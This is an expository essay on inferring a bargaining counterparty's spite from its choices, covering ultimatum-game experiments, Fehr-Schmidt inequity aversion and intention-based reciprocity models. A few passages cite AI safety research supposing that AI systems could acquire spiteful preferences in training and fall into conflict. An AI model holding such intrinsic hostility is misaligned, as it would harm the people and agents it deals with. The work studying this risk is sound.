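# Inferring a bargaining counterparty's spite from its choices

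## Spite in bargaining and why a counterparty would want to detect it

In the study of bargaining, spite is a preference, held for its own sake, that another party should get less. Economists, psychologists and biologists study it mostly through choices in which someone gives up money or another good and so leaves someone else with less. These choices are easy to observe, but their motive is not. When a counterparty (the other side in a negotiation) turns down a profitable deal, the negotiator usually has little evidence of the reason beyond the refusal itself.

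Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, describe this kind of refusal in an experiment by Pillutla and Murnighan (1996). An anonymous person offered each participant $2 out of $20 and would keep the other $18. Participants knew the total and knew they would get $1 if they refused. They believed the person making the offer also knew about the $1. Over a third of participants refused, which cost each of them $1 and the other person $18.

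At least five explanations fit the refusal. The participant may have felt envy and disliked getting so much less than the stranger. They may have wanted revenge for an offer that felt insulting. They may have been spiteful, and glad to cost the stranger $18 however generous the offer was. They may have wanted a reputation for toughness, which brings a negotiator better offers later. Or they may have refused by mistake, because they misread the rules or followed a habit from daily life, where people deal with each other repeatedly and turning down a bad offer is often worthwhile.

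Reputation is an unlikely motive because the other person was anonymous. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Why Social Preferences Matter*, take seriously the objection that subjects act out of habit, but answer that the vast majority understand the difference between a single encounter and a repeated one. Pillutla and Murnighan found that anger predicted refusals better than judgements of unfairness did. That somewhat favours revenge as the motive, although people who hate being behind can get angry as well.

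### The ultimatum game

Pillutla and Murnighan modified the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. In the original game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a fixed sum, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. Both players receive their proposed shares if the responder accepts and nothing if the responder refuses. There is no counter-offer or second round.

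When players care only about money, game theorists solve the game by reasoning backwards. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount because it is better than nothing. A proposer who knows this offers the smallest unit of money and keeps the rest.

In experiments, people do not play this way. Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, reports that in the first experiment, with 4 or 10 German marks to divide, proposers offered 37% on average, and 7 of the 21 offered an equal split. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer was 32% and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers. Hundreds of experiments have followed. According to Fehr and Fischbacher, responders refuse offers below 20% of the sum with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6, and refuse less often as the offer rises. The pattern holds with $100 to $400 at stake in the United States, and with two to three months' wages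 in other countries.

Many proposers seem to anticipate the refusals. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, report that responders receive roughly 40% of the sum on average. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, people typically give away only about 20%.

### Utility and the weight on the other's payoff

To compare motives, economists separate what people receive from how much they want it. A party's material payoff is the money or resources it ends up with. Its utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much the party prefers them, and this number can depend on what others receive. For two parties, Fehr and Charness use a simple form:

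utility = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

Here w is the weight a party puts on the other's payoff. A selfish party has w = 0. A positive w means the party would give something up to benefit the other, and a negative w means it gains from the other's loss. Fehr and Charness allow w to take one value when the party has less than the other and a second when it has more. In the Fehr-Schmidt model of inequality aversion, the first value is negative and the second is positive.

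The refusal in Pillutla and Murnighan's experiment puts an upper bound on w. Accepting $2 while the other keeps $18 gives the participant utility 2(1 − w) + 18w. Refusing gives 1(1 − w), since the participant gets $1 and the other gets nothing. Refusing is better when w is below −1/17, or about −0.06. That is very mild hostility, and it suffices because the participant gives up only $1 to deprive the other of $18. In the ordinary ultimatum game, which has no $1 fallback, a responder would need a w below −0.125 to refuse the same offer.

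This calculation assumes that the responder chose deliberately and had nothing to gain later. Someone who refuses for the sake of reputation can have a w of zero, and someone who refuses by mistake can have any w. Envy, revenge and plain spite all produce a negative w at the moment of refusal. They differ in what w would have been in other circumstances, such as after a generous offer or with the responder ahead, and that cannot be inferred from a single refusal.

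### What counts as spite

In 2023 Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, called an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". They work on conflict between advanced AI systems, and their concern was that such systems might acquire hostile preferences in training, but the definition fits any agent. They name three kinds:

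- Generalized spite: the agent values frustrating the preferences of others in general.
- Vengefulness: the agent values harming those who, as it sees things, have wronged it or broken a norm.
- Group-specific spite: the agent values harming those whom it associates with a particular group.

They think a general wish to do great harm to others is rare in humans, but a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is ubiquitous. They also think willingness to do such harm to members of other groups is more widespread than generalized spite.

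The word "intrinsically" excludes strategic punishment, which is harm done to gain something later through deterrence or reputation. Taylor makes the same distinction in *Measurement Research Agenda*, a plan for testing AI systems, because deterrence and norm enforcement are often desirable, and a test that confuses them with a taste for punishment would flag the wrong agents. Taylor also holds that a system prefers a consequence only if, across a wide range of contexts, it chooses actions that it believes make that consequence more likely. A single refused offer is therefore far from enough to establish such a preference.

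Economists often define spite more narrowly. For Fehr and Fischbacher, a spiteful or envious person values the other's material payoff negatively, whatever the distribution and however fairly the other has behaved. Fehr and Charness describe such a person as having a negative w whether behind or ahead. This definition excludes revenge, because a vengeful person may wish others well until someone provokes them.

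Other fields define spite by behaviour. According to Marcus and colleagues, evolutionary biologists since Hamilton have used the word for behaviour that harms both the actor and the recipient, and legal theorists use it for a litigant's willingness to reduce his own payoff to reduce his opponent's. Their own definition also requires harm to the actor, because this separates spite from ordinary aggression, which can be profitable.

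Defining spite by the act alone doesn't identify the motive. In *Spite and Strong Reciprocity in the Bargaining Game*, Radulović and Mojašević (2021) distinguish spiteful behaviour from spite as a preference. They asked Serbian law students to imagine owning a used textbook together with another student, who offered them 1,000 dinars to keep it. If they refused, the book would be sold to a third party. When that sale would also have brought each student 1,000 dinars, 64.5% refused the offer. When it would have brought each only 800, 34.4% still refused, which would have left them 200 dinars worse off. Radulović and Mojašević count the costly refusals as spiteful behaviour, but acknowledge that a dislike of inequality or a wish to respond to unfair treatment could have produced them. The choices were hypothetical, so no student lost money by refusing.

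From here on, *spite* has the broad meaning that Macé and colleagues give it, with material payoff standing in for whatever the other party wants. Economists tend to mean something narrower, *unconditional spite*, which shows even when the agent is ahead and unprovoked. Neither definition requires the agent to harm itself. Accepting a loss to make the other party lose is evidence of spite, but a party can be spiteful without ever getting a chance to do harm at a loss it would accept. Envy is a borderline case, because someone who dislikes being behind may want the other to have less only to close the gap, and might be just as happy to close it by catching up.

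### How spite shrinks the range of possible deals

Marcus and colleagues cite a legal scholar who describes divorce negotiations as a contest in which the parties, out of spite, destroy part of what they are dividing. Such destruction is puzzling if the parties are selfish. Clifton (2020) sets out the usual model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Two sides dispute something worth d, the first would win a fight with probability p, and fighting costs each of them c. The first side can expect pd − c from the fight, and the second (1 − p)d − c. If they settle in proportion to their chances of winning, by a division or a lottery, each can expect c more than it would from fighting.

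Suppose two parties, A and B, can split a pie worth 10 or fight over it. A fight destroys 4, and each side has an even chance of taking the remaining 6, so each expects 3 from fighting. If both are selfish and risk-neutral, each accepts any share of at least 3, so both accept any split that gives A between 3 and 7.

Now let A care about B's payoff. The arithmetic is easier with utility in the form own payoff plus b times the other's payoff, which ranks outcomes in the same way as the earlier form when b = w/(1 − w). The fight is worth 3 + 3b to A, and a share x of the pie is worth x + b(10 − x). A therefore accepts x only if

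x ≥ (3 − 7b)/(1 − b)

A's smallest acceptable share is 3 if A is selfish, 4.33 if b = −0.5 and 5 if b = −1. The same formula gives B's smallest acceptable share.

| A's b | B's b | Shares for A that both accept | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 to 7 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 4.33 to 7 | 2.67 |
| −1 | 0 | 5 to 7 | 2 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 4.33 to 5.67 | 1.33 |
| −1 | −1 | 5 only | 0 |

The range shrinks because destruction hurts a spiteful party less. Compared with an equal split, the fight lowers a selfish A's expected utility by 2 units. At b = −0.5 it lowers A's expected utility by only 1, because B's expected loss offsets half of A's own. At b = −1 the two losses cancel out. Macé and colleagues describe this mechanism and add that winning also becomes more rewarding because the loser is left with less. In this example, that extra reward does not change the total, because with even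 odds A is as likely to suffer B's victory as to enjoy its own.

The range need not vanish, however. The formula can be rewritten as 3 − 4b/(1 − b), which means that A asks for what it would expect from the fight plus a fraction of the 4 that a deal would save. That fraction is one third at b = −0.5 and one half at b = −1, and it approaches but never reaches one as b falls without limit. A selfish B asks for none of the saving, so some room for a deal with A always remains. If both parties are spiteful, a range remains as long as their fractions add up to less than one. Two parties at b = −1 each ask for half, which leaves a single possible deal, and if either were more hostile there would be none.

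These are strong preferences. A b of −0.5 corresponds to w = −1, the edge of the range that Fehr and Charness allow, and no finite w corresponds to b = −1. A party with w = −0.25 would ask for 3.67, only a little more than a selfish one. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton also treats pure spite as an unlikely extreme, in which an agent acts as if its only aim were to minimise what the other wants. He expects milder spite to cause harm by worsening other causes of conflict.

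One of those causes is private information. If A and B knew each other's b, they could find a deal in any of the cases in the table. But b is part of a party's type, the preferences that it knows and others can only infer. Suppose B is selfish and makes a single final offer, and the two fight if A refuses. B thinks that A is spiteful (b = −1) with probability q and otherwise selfish. Either type would accept an offer of 5, which leaves B with 5. A selfish A would also accept 3, which leaves B with 7, but a spiteful A would refuse it, and the fight is worth 3 to B. The low offer therefore brings B 7 − 4q on average, which is more than 5 whenever q is below one half. At q = 1/3, B makes the low offer, expects 5.67, and ends up in a fight one time in three, although a deal was available every time.

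If B could tell the types apart, it would offer 3 to a selfish A and 5 to a spiteful one. It would never fight, and its expected payoff would rise by 0.67 to 6.33, so the information is worth 0.67 to B. A spiteful A would get 5 instead of the 3 it expects from a fight, but at b = −1 it values the two outcomes equally, because B's payoff also rises by 2. A cannot credibly announce its type, because a selfish A would also want B to think it spiteful.

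B's problem is harder when A's refusal could have come from any of the five motives. Raising the offer to 5 is right if A has b = −1. If A refused by mistake, B could have repeated the offer of 3, and raising it gives away 2 unnecessarily. If A refused because the offer seemed insulting, an apology might achieve more than money. If A is refusing to look tough to future partners, a better offer rewards the tactic, and B can remove the reason for it by moving the talks out of public view.

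## First view: harmful choices express a dislike of unequal outcomes

A responder who refuses a small share may dislike ending up so far behind the proposer, without bearing the proposer any ill will. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt turned this idea into a model that economists could apply to many games. They call the motive inequity aversion, a willingness to give up some material payoff to make the outcome more equitable. It is self-centred because people compare their own payoff with other people's and ignore inequality among those others.

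Fehr and Schmidt wanted a single explanation for evidence that seemed contradictory. In two-person bargaining, people share fairly equally and refuse small shares. In competitive markets, they accept outcomes in which one side takes almost everything. Groups mostly fail to pay for something that benefits all members when the members cannot punish each other, and often succeed when they can. Fehr and Schmidt kept the usual assumption that people choose rationally, and added only that some people care about equality while others are selfish.

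They also point to evidence from outside these games. Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) asked people to rank outcomes that gave various amounts to themselves and another person. When their own income was held fixed, people ranked equal outcomes well above those in which the other person earned more. Many also disliked earning more than the other person, though less strongly. Clark and Oswald (1996) estimated a comparison wage for each of roughly 10,000 British people, which was what someone with their characteristics could expect to earn. Other things being equal, people with a higher comparison wage were less satisfied with their jobs.

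### The utility function

Let x be a person's own payoff and y the other's. In the two-player version of the model, the person's utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The envy parameter α (alpha) is the utility lost for each unit the person is behind, and the guilt parameter β (beta) is the utility lost for each unit the person is ahead. With two players, only one of these losses can apply at a time. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.25 gets a utility of 6 from an equal split of 12, 0 from having 4 while the other has 8, and 7 from having 8 while the other has 4. With more than two players, the person's total loss is the average of the losses from comparison with each of the others.

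Fehr and Schmidt require β ≤ α, so that being ahead never hurts more than being behind by the same amount. They also require 0 ≤ β < 1. The lower limit excludes people who enjoy being ahead. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. At β = 1, they would be willing to throw a dollar away just to narrow the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible.

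Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on α, which measures how much a person dislikes being behind. A person who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the other person more than (1 + α)/α dollars. This threshold is $2 when α = 1 and $1.25 when α = 4, and Fehr and Schmidt think some people have an α as high as 4.

Rewriting the function shows the weight w that a person puts on the other's payoff. For someone who is behind, U equals (1 + α)x − αy, so w = −α. For someone who is ahead, U equals (1 − β)x + βy, so w = β. The same person is therefore hostile when behind and benevolent, or at worst indifferent, when ahead. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) contrasts this pattern with unconditional spite.

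### When a responder refuses

Suppose that the proposer offers the responder a share s of a sum worth 1, with s below one half. Accepting leaves the responder behind by 1 − 2s and gives a utility of s − α(1 − 2s). Refusing leaves both with nothing and gives a utility of 0. The responder therefore refuses if

s < α/(1 + 2α)

An observer who sees a responder with these preferences refuse a share s can infer that α is greater than s/(1 − 2s).

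| Share refused | α must exceed | Proposer's loss per unit the responder gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.5 |

The last column shows why the bound rises so steeply. A responder who refuses a share of 0.2 gives up 0.2 and costs the proposer 0.8, so even mild envy makes the refusal worthwhile. Refusing 0.4 costs the proposer only 0.6, so only a strongly envious responder would do it. Refusing a nearly equal offer is therefore much stronger evidence of strong envy than refusing a very low one. Acceptances put an upper limit on α, so a responder who refuses 0.2 but accepts 0.3 has an α between 0.33 and 0.75.

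No responder in the model refuses half or more. As α rises, the smallest acceptable share approaches one half but never reaches it. At shares above one half, the responder is ahead and gets s − β(2s − 1) from accepting, which is positive for any β below 1. Refusing would restore equality, but a responder offered 0.6 would have to give up all of it to remove a lead of 0.2.

These bounds assume that utility falls in proportion to the gap. In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) found that aversion to being behind rose less than proportionally with the gap in a large representative Dutch sample. If so, an α calculated from a refused offer of 0.4, where the gap is small, overstates how much the same person minds each unit of a large gap.

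The bounds also depend on the assumption that the responder regards an equal split as fair. Fehr and Schmidt defend this assumption for laboratory experiments, where subjects arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random. Real negotiators may compare themselves with someone other than their counterparty. Fehr and Schmidt cite a study by Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), who found that wages in other school districts strongly affected bargaining between teachers' unions and school boards. An observer calculating α from a union's refusal would first have to know which districts the union was using for comparison.

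### Calibrating the model

Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of α and β that fitted the ultimatum game, then checked whether it also fitted other games. They started with responders. Because every ultimatum experiment includes some who refuse offers close to half, they assumed that 10% of people have a very high α. They based the rest of the α distribution on the shares that responders typically insist on.

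| α | Share of people | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | any |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 |

In the model, proposers know this distribution but cannot tell which kind of responder they face. If a selfish proposer offers one quarter, 60% of responders accept and the proposer expects 0.45. If the offer is one third, 90% accept and the proposer expects 0.60. If it is four ninths, everyone accepts but the proposer keeps only 0.56. A selfish proposer therefore offers one third. A proposer with β between 0.235 and 0.5 offers four ninths, and one with β above 0.5 offers half.

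In experiments, roughly 40% of proposers offer half the money, 30% offer between 0.4 and 0.5 of it, and 30% offer less than 0.4. Fehr and Schmidt therefore assumed that 40% of people have a β of 0.6, 30% have a β of 0.25, and 30% have a β of 0.

These numbers imply a lot of hostility among people who are behind. An α of 1 means w = −1, and 40% of the population has an α of at least 1. Rotemberg claims in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* that his model, in which people get angry at others who show too little altruism, fits the ultimatum game with more plausible parameter values.

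### The same people in markets and groups

The strongest support for the model comes from games in which most people act selfishly. In 1991 Roth, Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir ran a market game in four countries. Nine proposers competed to make a deal with one responder, who could accept or refuse the highest offer. The losing proposers got nothing. After five or six rounds, the responder was getting the whole sum in every country.

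Fehr and Schmidt prove that the outcome would be the same for any values of α and β that their model allows, so we cannot infer from it whether these proposers cared about fairness. A proposer who holds back does not make the outcome more equal, because another proposer will make the deal. By bidding slightly more, the proposer gains money and gets ahead of the other proposers, so even someone who hates inequality outbids the rest.

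Competition among responders works similarly. Güth, Marchand and Rullière (1997) had one proposer face five responders, any of whom could take the offer. By the fifth and last round, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15% of the sum. In the model, a responder has no reason to refuse a low offer if somebody else will accept it, since refusing cannot prevent the inequality. One responder with α = 0 is enough to remove the others' reason to refuse, and under the calibrated distribution a group of five includes at least one such responder 83% of the time.

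Fehr and Schmidt conclude that competition makes fairness irrelevant only if no competitor can enforce a more equal outcome by destroying some of the surplus. Labour markets often fail this condition, because a worker who has accepted a low wage can still respond with low effort. An observer can therefore learn little about a party's α or β from hard bargaining in a competitive market, since their effects appear when the party has the power to destroy some of the surplus.

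Public good games are a second test. Each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pool. Every unit contributed returns less than one unit to each member but more than one unit to the group as a whole, so a selfish member contributes nothing. With a typical return of 0.5, a member needs a β above 0.5 to consider contributing. In a group of four, one member with a lower β is enough to stop everyone from contributing, because the others would hate to end up with less than the free rider. All four have a high enough β in only 2.6% of groups. Across the 12 sets of results that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the final round, a smaller majority than the model predicts.

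The result changed when Fehr and Gächter (1996) let members pay to reduce each other's payoffs after seeing the contributions. About 80% of subjects contributed everything in the final round, although most of the same people had contributed little or nothing in the version without punishment. In the model, contributors earn less than free riders, and contributors with a high α will pay to reduce the free riders' payoffs. Selfish members therefore contribute to avoid punishment. Under the calibrated distribution, 61% of groups of four include enough potential punishers for full cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt get this figure by assuming that people with high α also have high β, which they acknowledge is not fully realistic.

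The model does worse in the dictator game. It predicts that someone with β above 0.5 will give half and everyone else will give nothing, but in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, 60% of subjects gave an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that dislike of being ahead may not be proportional to the lead, which would allow intermediate gifts without changing their main results for the other games.

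Fehr and Schmidt describe their comparison across games as a rather crude test. It compares the behaviour of whole populations, rather than measuring a person's α in one game and using it to predict what that person would do in another. They also accept that a positive α may partly reflect a wish to punish bad intentions.

### Bolton and Ockenfels

Bolton and Ockenfels's *ERC* (2000) presents a similar model, in which people care about their own payoff and their share of the total payoff. For a given amount of money, a person is happiest when their share equals the average share of the others. With two players, the two models often give the same predictions.

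The two models differ more in larger groups, because in Bolton and Ockenfels's model people compare themselves with the group average, whereas in Fehr and Schmidt's they compare themselves with each other person separately. In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, a contributor who is below the average because of one free rider could move closer to it equally well by punishing another contributor. Yet in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, contributors mostly punished free riders. Fehr and Schmidt also describe an experiment by Charness and Rabin (2002), in which a third player chose between 575 for each of three players and a division of 900, 300 and 600, where the chooser got the 600. The chooser gets a third of the total either way, so Bolton and Ockenfels's model predicts that the chooser will take the extra 25. But 54% of subjects chose the equal division.

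The models predict different choices even with two players if the ultimatum game is changed so that a refusal leaves each player with 10% of their proposed amount. The responder then gets the same share of the total whether they accept or refuse, so in Bolton and Ockenfels's model they always accept. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, refusing shrinks the gap between the players to a tenth, and the responder refuses the same shares as in the ordinary game.

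### People who enjoy being ahead

Fehr and Schmidt say that people with a negative β, who like having more than others, clearly exist. They leave such people out because including them would have almost no effect on the outcomes of the games they study. A responder offered less than half is behind, so β plays no part in the decision. Someone with a negative β bids even more eagerly against competitors and, like a selfish person, contributes nothing to a public good.

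An ultimatum offer may not reveal whether the proposer has a negative β, even though proposers are ahead in most ultimatum games. With full information about the responder, a selfish proposer and one with a negative β both offer the smallest share that the responder will accept. Fehr and Schmidt note that the effect of a negative β is ambiguous when the proposer is uncertain about the responder. Under their calibrated distribution, however, one can check that a proposer with a negative β offers one third, as a selfish proposer does, no matter how negative β is. A lower offer would put the proposer further ahead if the responder accepted, but the higher risk of refusal cancels out that advantage. The 30% of people to whom Fehr and Schmidt assigned a β of 0 could therefore include any number who enjoy being ahead.

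A public good game with punishment could in principle expose some people who like being ahead. A free rider already has more than the contributors and might pay to widen the gap. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that in a group of four, when it costs half a unit to take a unit from someone else, only a free rider with a β of −3 or lower would do this. At a cost of 0.2 units, β would still have to be about −0.75 or lower. They consider such values implausible, so if free riders don't punish contributors, they could still have a milder taste for being ahead.

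### Why refusals cannot separate envy from spite

An unconditionally spiteful responder puts a weight of −k on the proposer's payoff, whether behind or ahead. Accepting a share s gives the responder a utility of (1 + k)s − k(1 − s), and refusing gives 0, so the responder refuses if s is below k/(1 + 2k). This is the Fehr-Schmidt rule with k in place of α, so the two motives produce the same refusals at every offer below one half. Repeating the game with other offers would give a more precise estimate of the parameter, but would not show whether it measures envy or spite.

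Generous offers don't help either. A spiteful responder also accepts half or more, so accepting such an offer is no sign of goodwill. Refusing 0.6 means giving up 0.6 to deprive the proposer of 0.4, and no spiteful person with a finite k would pay more than a dollar to deprive the proposer of one.

The modified game of Pillutla and Murnighan separates the motives slightly better, because a participant who refused ended up $1 ahead. An unconditionally spiteful participant would refuse if k were above 1/17, as calculated earlier. An envious one would refuse if α were above (1 + β)/16, which puts the cut-off between 1/16 and 1/15, since β cannot exceed α. The difference is far too small for an observer to detect from a refusal.

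To distinguish envy from spite, an observer has to see the counterparty choose while it is ahead, at a price low enough that a spiteful party would pay it. Suppose a party can pay 1 to destroy 3 of the other's money. The table compares an envious party (α = 1, β = 0.25) with an unconditionally spiteful one (w = −1).

| Choice | Envious party | Unconditionally spiteful party |
|---|---|---|
| Offered 0.3 in the ultimatum game | Refuses | Refuses |
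| Offered 0.6 in the ultimatum game | Accepts | Accepts |
| Has 4, other has 8, can pay 1 to destroy 3 | Pays | Pays |
| Has 8, other has 4, can pay 1 to destroy 3 | Does not pay | Pays |

Only the last choice distinguishes them. At that price, a party that is ahead pays if its w is below −0.5, which in the Fehr-Schmidt model would mean a β below −0.5. A party that declines could still be mildly spiteful. To find out, the observer would need to offer it a cheaper way to do harm.

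## Second view: harmful choices repay unkind treatment

On the second view, people refuse an offer because they want to hurt someone who has treated them unkindly, and they might accept the same money from someone who had not. A responder offered 2 out of 10 therefore cares a great deal whether the proposer was greedy or had nothing better to give. An inequity-averse responder, who looks only at the two players' payoffs, would treat both cases alike.

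Economists call the desire to repay unkind treatment negative reciprocity. Unlike strategic punishment, it does not depend on any later gain, so it should appear even between strangers who will never meet again. To demonstrate it, experimenters have to keep the payoffs fixed and change only what the proposer seems to have intended.

### The same offer with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) used mini-ultimatum games in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, in which the proposer has only two offers to choose from. One was always 8/2, meaning 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The alternative was 5/5 in one game and 10/0 in another. In both games, a responder facing the 8/2 offer could take 2 or leave both players with nothing, so anyone who cared only about final payoffs would make the same choice in both. According to Fehr and Schmidt, 45% of responders refused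 8/2 when the proposer could have offered 5/5, but only 9% refused it when the alternative was 10/0.

These figures also cast doubt on the α values that Fehr and Schmidt chose in 1999. Refusing 8/2 requires an α above 1/3. Their distribution gives 70% of people an α that high, so 70% should have refused in both games. They had fitted the distribution to ordinary ultimatum games, where the proposer can offer an equal split, so some of what they counted as envy was probably anger at proposers who had passed up a fairer offer.

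The 9% refusal rate may understate how many people would refuse out of envy alone. Some envious responders may have accepted 8/2 out of gratitude, because the proposer chose it over the less generous 10/0. Offers from proposers with no choice are a better baseline. When Falk and colleagues forced proposers to offer 8/2, a significant number of responders still refused.

Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996) varied what the proposer knew. Their subjects bargained over 100 chips, and in one treatment each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money gave the responder 75 chips. Responders refused unequal splits of the money much more often when they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference in value. The payoffs were the same either way, but a proposer who was unaware of the difference had an excuse for offering an unequal split.

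These results fit a wish to punish greedy acts, but they also fit a wish to punish greedy people. Levine's model represents the second wish by making a person's regard for another depend on the other's type.

### Three measures of kindness

To predict refusals from intentions, a theorist needs a measure of how kind an act was. Rabin (1993) proposed comparing what a person gave with what that person could have given. In his model, two players choose at the same time, and each player's kindness to the other is

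kindness = (payoff given − fair payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

These are all payoffs to the other player. The highest and lowest are the most and least the player could have given, and the fair payoff is halfway between them. To calculate the fair payoff, Rabin ignores wasteful options, where a different choice would have made one player better off without hurting the other.

If the proposer expects the responder to accept, the kindness of the 8/2 offer depends on the alternative. If the alternative was 5/5, the proposer could have given the responder 2 or 5, so the fair payoff is 3.5 and the offer's kindness is −1.5/3, or −0.5. If the alternative was 10/0, the fair payoff is 1 and the offer's kindness is +0.5.

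The proposer's expectation matters because the same act can be kind or unkind depending on what the person expected to result. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose between a boxing match and a ballet, and both most want to go together. Bob is being kind if he goes to the boxing expecting Ann to be there, but he is avoiding her if he goes expecting her to be at the ballet. To judge Bob, Ann has to form a belief about his beliefs. In ordinary game theory, a player's utility doesn't depend on such beliefs, so Rabin used psychological game theory, an extension that Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti developed in 1989.

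In Rabin's model, a player's utility is

utility = own payoff + other's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

In Rabin's model, a player gains by being less kind when the other player's kindness is negative. Fehr and Schmidt object that the model's formula adds money to a number that has no unit, so its predictions can change with the unit of money. In the mini-ultimatum game, refusing 8/2 has a kindness of −1, the lowest possible, and accepting it has a kindness of 0. If the alternative was 5/5, accepting gives the responder a utility of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and refusing gives 0, so the responder accepts. If we count the same money in units of ten, accepting gives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and refusing still gives 0, so the responder refuses. For the same reason, kindness matters less in the model as the stakes rise.

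Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) extended the theory to games in which players move in turn. In such games, Rabin's model allows odd results, such as a second player who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma whatever the first player has done. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger avoid this by having players revise their beliefs about each other's intentions after every move and respond to the revised beliefs. They also measure kindness in money, without dividing by the range. The 8/2 offer then has a kindness of −1.5 (2 − 3.5) when the alternative is 5/5, and +1 (2 − 1) when the alternative is 10/0.

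In effect, the responder values an outcome at their own payoff plus b times the proposer's payoff, where b is the proposer's kindness times the responder's sensitivity to it. The responder refuses 8/2 only if b is below −0.25. When the proposer's alternative is 5/5, responders with a sensitivity above 1/6 refuse. When it is 10/0, b is positive and no responder refuses.

Falk and Fischbacher (2006) combine intentions with inequality by multiplying the gap between the two payoffs by an intention factor. The gap is −6 for a responder who gets 2 while the proposer gets 8. The factor is 1 if the proposer could have offered more without ending up behind the responder, and ε, a number between 0 and 1, if the proposer had no better offer to make. Cases where a better offer existed but would have left the proposer behind fall in between. Each responder has their own ε. A responder with an ε of 0 minds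 only inequality that the proposer could have avoided, while one with an ε of 1 minds all inequality equally.

| Proposer's alternative to 8/2 | Rabin | Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger | Falk and Fischbacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −6 |
| None | 0 | 0 | −6ε |
| 10/0 | +0.5 | +1 | −6ε |

By all three measures, an 8/2 offer is least kind when the proposer could have offered 5/5. Only Falk and Fischbacher's measure gives anyone a reason to refuse in the other two cases, and some responders did refuse in both. But their model is more complicated, with an extra parameter for each person.

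In these models, kindness depends on beliefs, so expectations of hostility can confirm themselves. This complicates any inference about a counterparty's character, because two hostile players could have got on well, with the same preferences, if they had started with different expectations. In Rabin's model, when the stakes are small enough, there is always one equilibrium in which both players are nice to each other and another in which both are hostile. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger show that a proposer may even make an offer that is certain to fail, because each side believes that the other wants to hurt it. Fehr and Schmidt consider it a weakness that the theories do not predict which equilibrium will occur.

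### Offers that nobody chose

If people refused offers only to repay unkind intentions, nobody would refuse an offer from a machine. Blount (1995) tested this by comparing the usual ultimatum game with versions in which a computer generated a random offer or a disinterested third party made the offer. Responders would accept significantly less from the computer than from a proposer who gained from a low offer, but they still refused some of the computer's offers. The minimum they would accept from the third party was not significantly lower than from the self-interested proposer. This third-party result is hard to explain on the second view, because responders had no greedy proposer to punish.

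Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, criticise Blount's design. Responders who faced a human proposer had also made decisions as proposers before learning which role would count, whereas those who faced the random device had not. In one treatment, Blount told subjects that other people were making the offers when the experimenters were, and some subjects may have noticed. These flaws weaken both the awkward result and the random-device result that favours the second view.

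Falk and colleagues ran a cleaner test with the moonlighting game. Two players start with 12 points each. Player A can take up to 6 points from player B or give B up to 6, and the experimenters triple any gift. B can then reward A, or pay up to 6 points to punish A, who loses 3 points for each point B pays. In one treatment, A chose freely. In the other, an experimenter went to each B's desk and threw two ten-sided dice to determine A's move.

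An unfair random device might make people angry, so Falk and colleagues matched the dice's probabilities to the choices of people who had played the game in an earlier experiment. For example, B had a 7% chance of losing 6 points and a 24% chance of receiving the maximum. Every B in both treatments saw these figures. Each B stated in advance how they would respond to every possible move, which let the experimenters compare responses to the same loss.

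Subjects reciprocated much less strongly when dice decided A's move. About 30% of them then neither rewarded nor punished, as selfish people would. When A chose the move, nobody behaved entirely selfishly; 40% both rewarded kind moves and punished unkind ones, 21% only rewarded and 15% only punished. Willingness to punish is therefore a poor guide to whether a person will also return favours.

Even so, subjects on average responded weakly to the dice throws, and some paid to hurt a player who had done nothing. A theory of intentions alone cannot explain this, so Falk and colleagues favour models that combine intentions with outcomes. They also report a referee's worry that their method exaggerates the effect of intentions. People might get angry about a bad throw only when it happens to them, but these subjects had to decide how to respond before the throw.

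Offerman (1999) found a similar pattern in another experiment with random offers. Subjects were 67% more likely to reduce the other player's payoff after a deliberate low offer than after a computer-generated one. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that intentions matter. They also show that a responder may refuse an offer, or pay to harm the other player, even when nobody is to blame.

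### Adding negative reciprocity to inequity aversion

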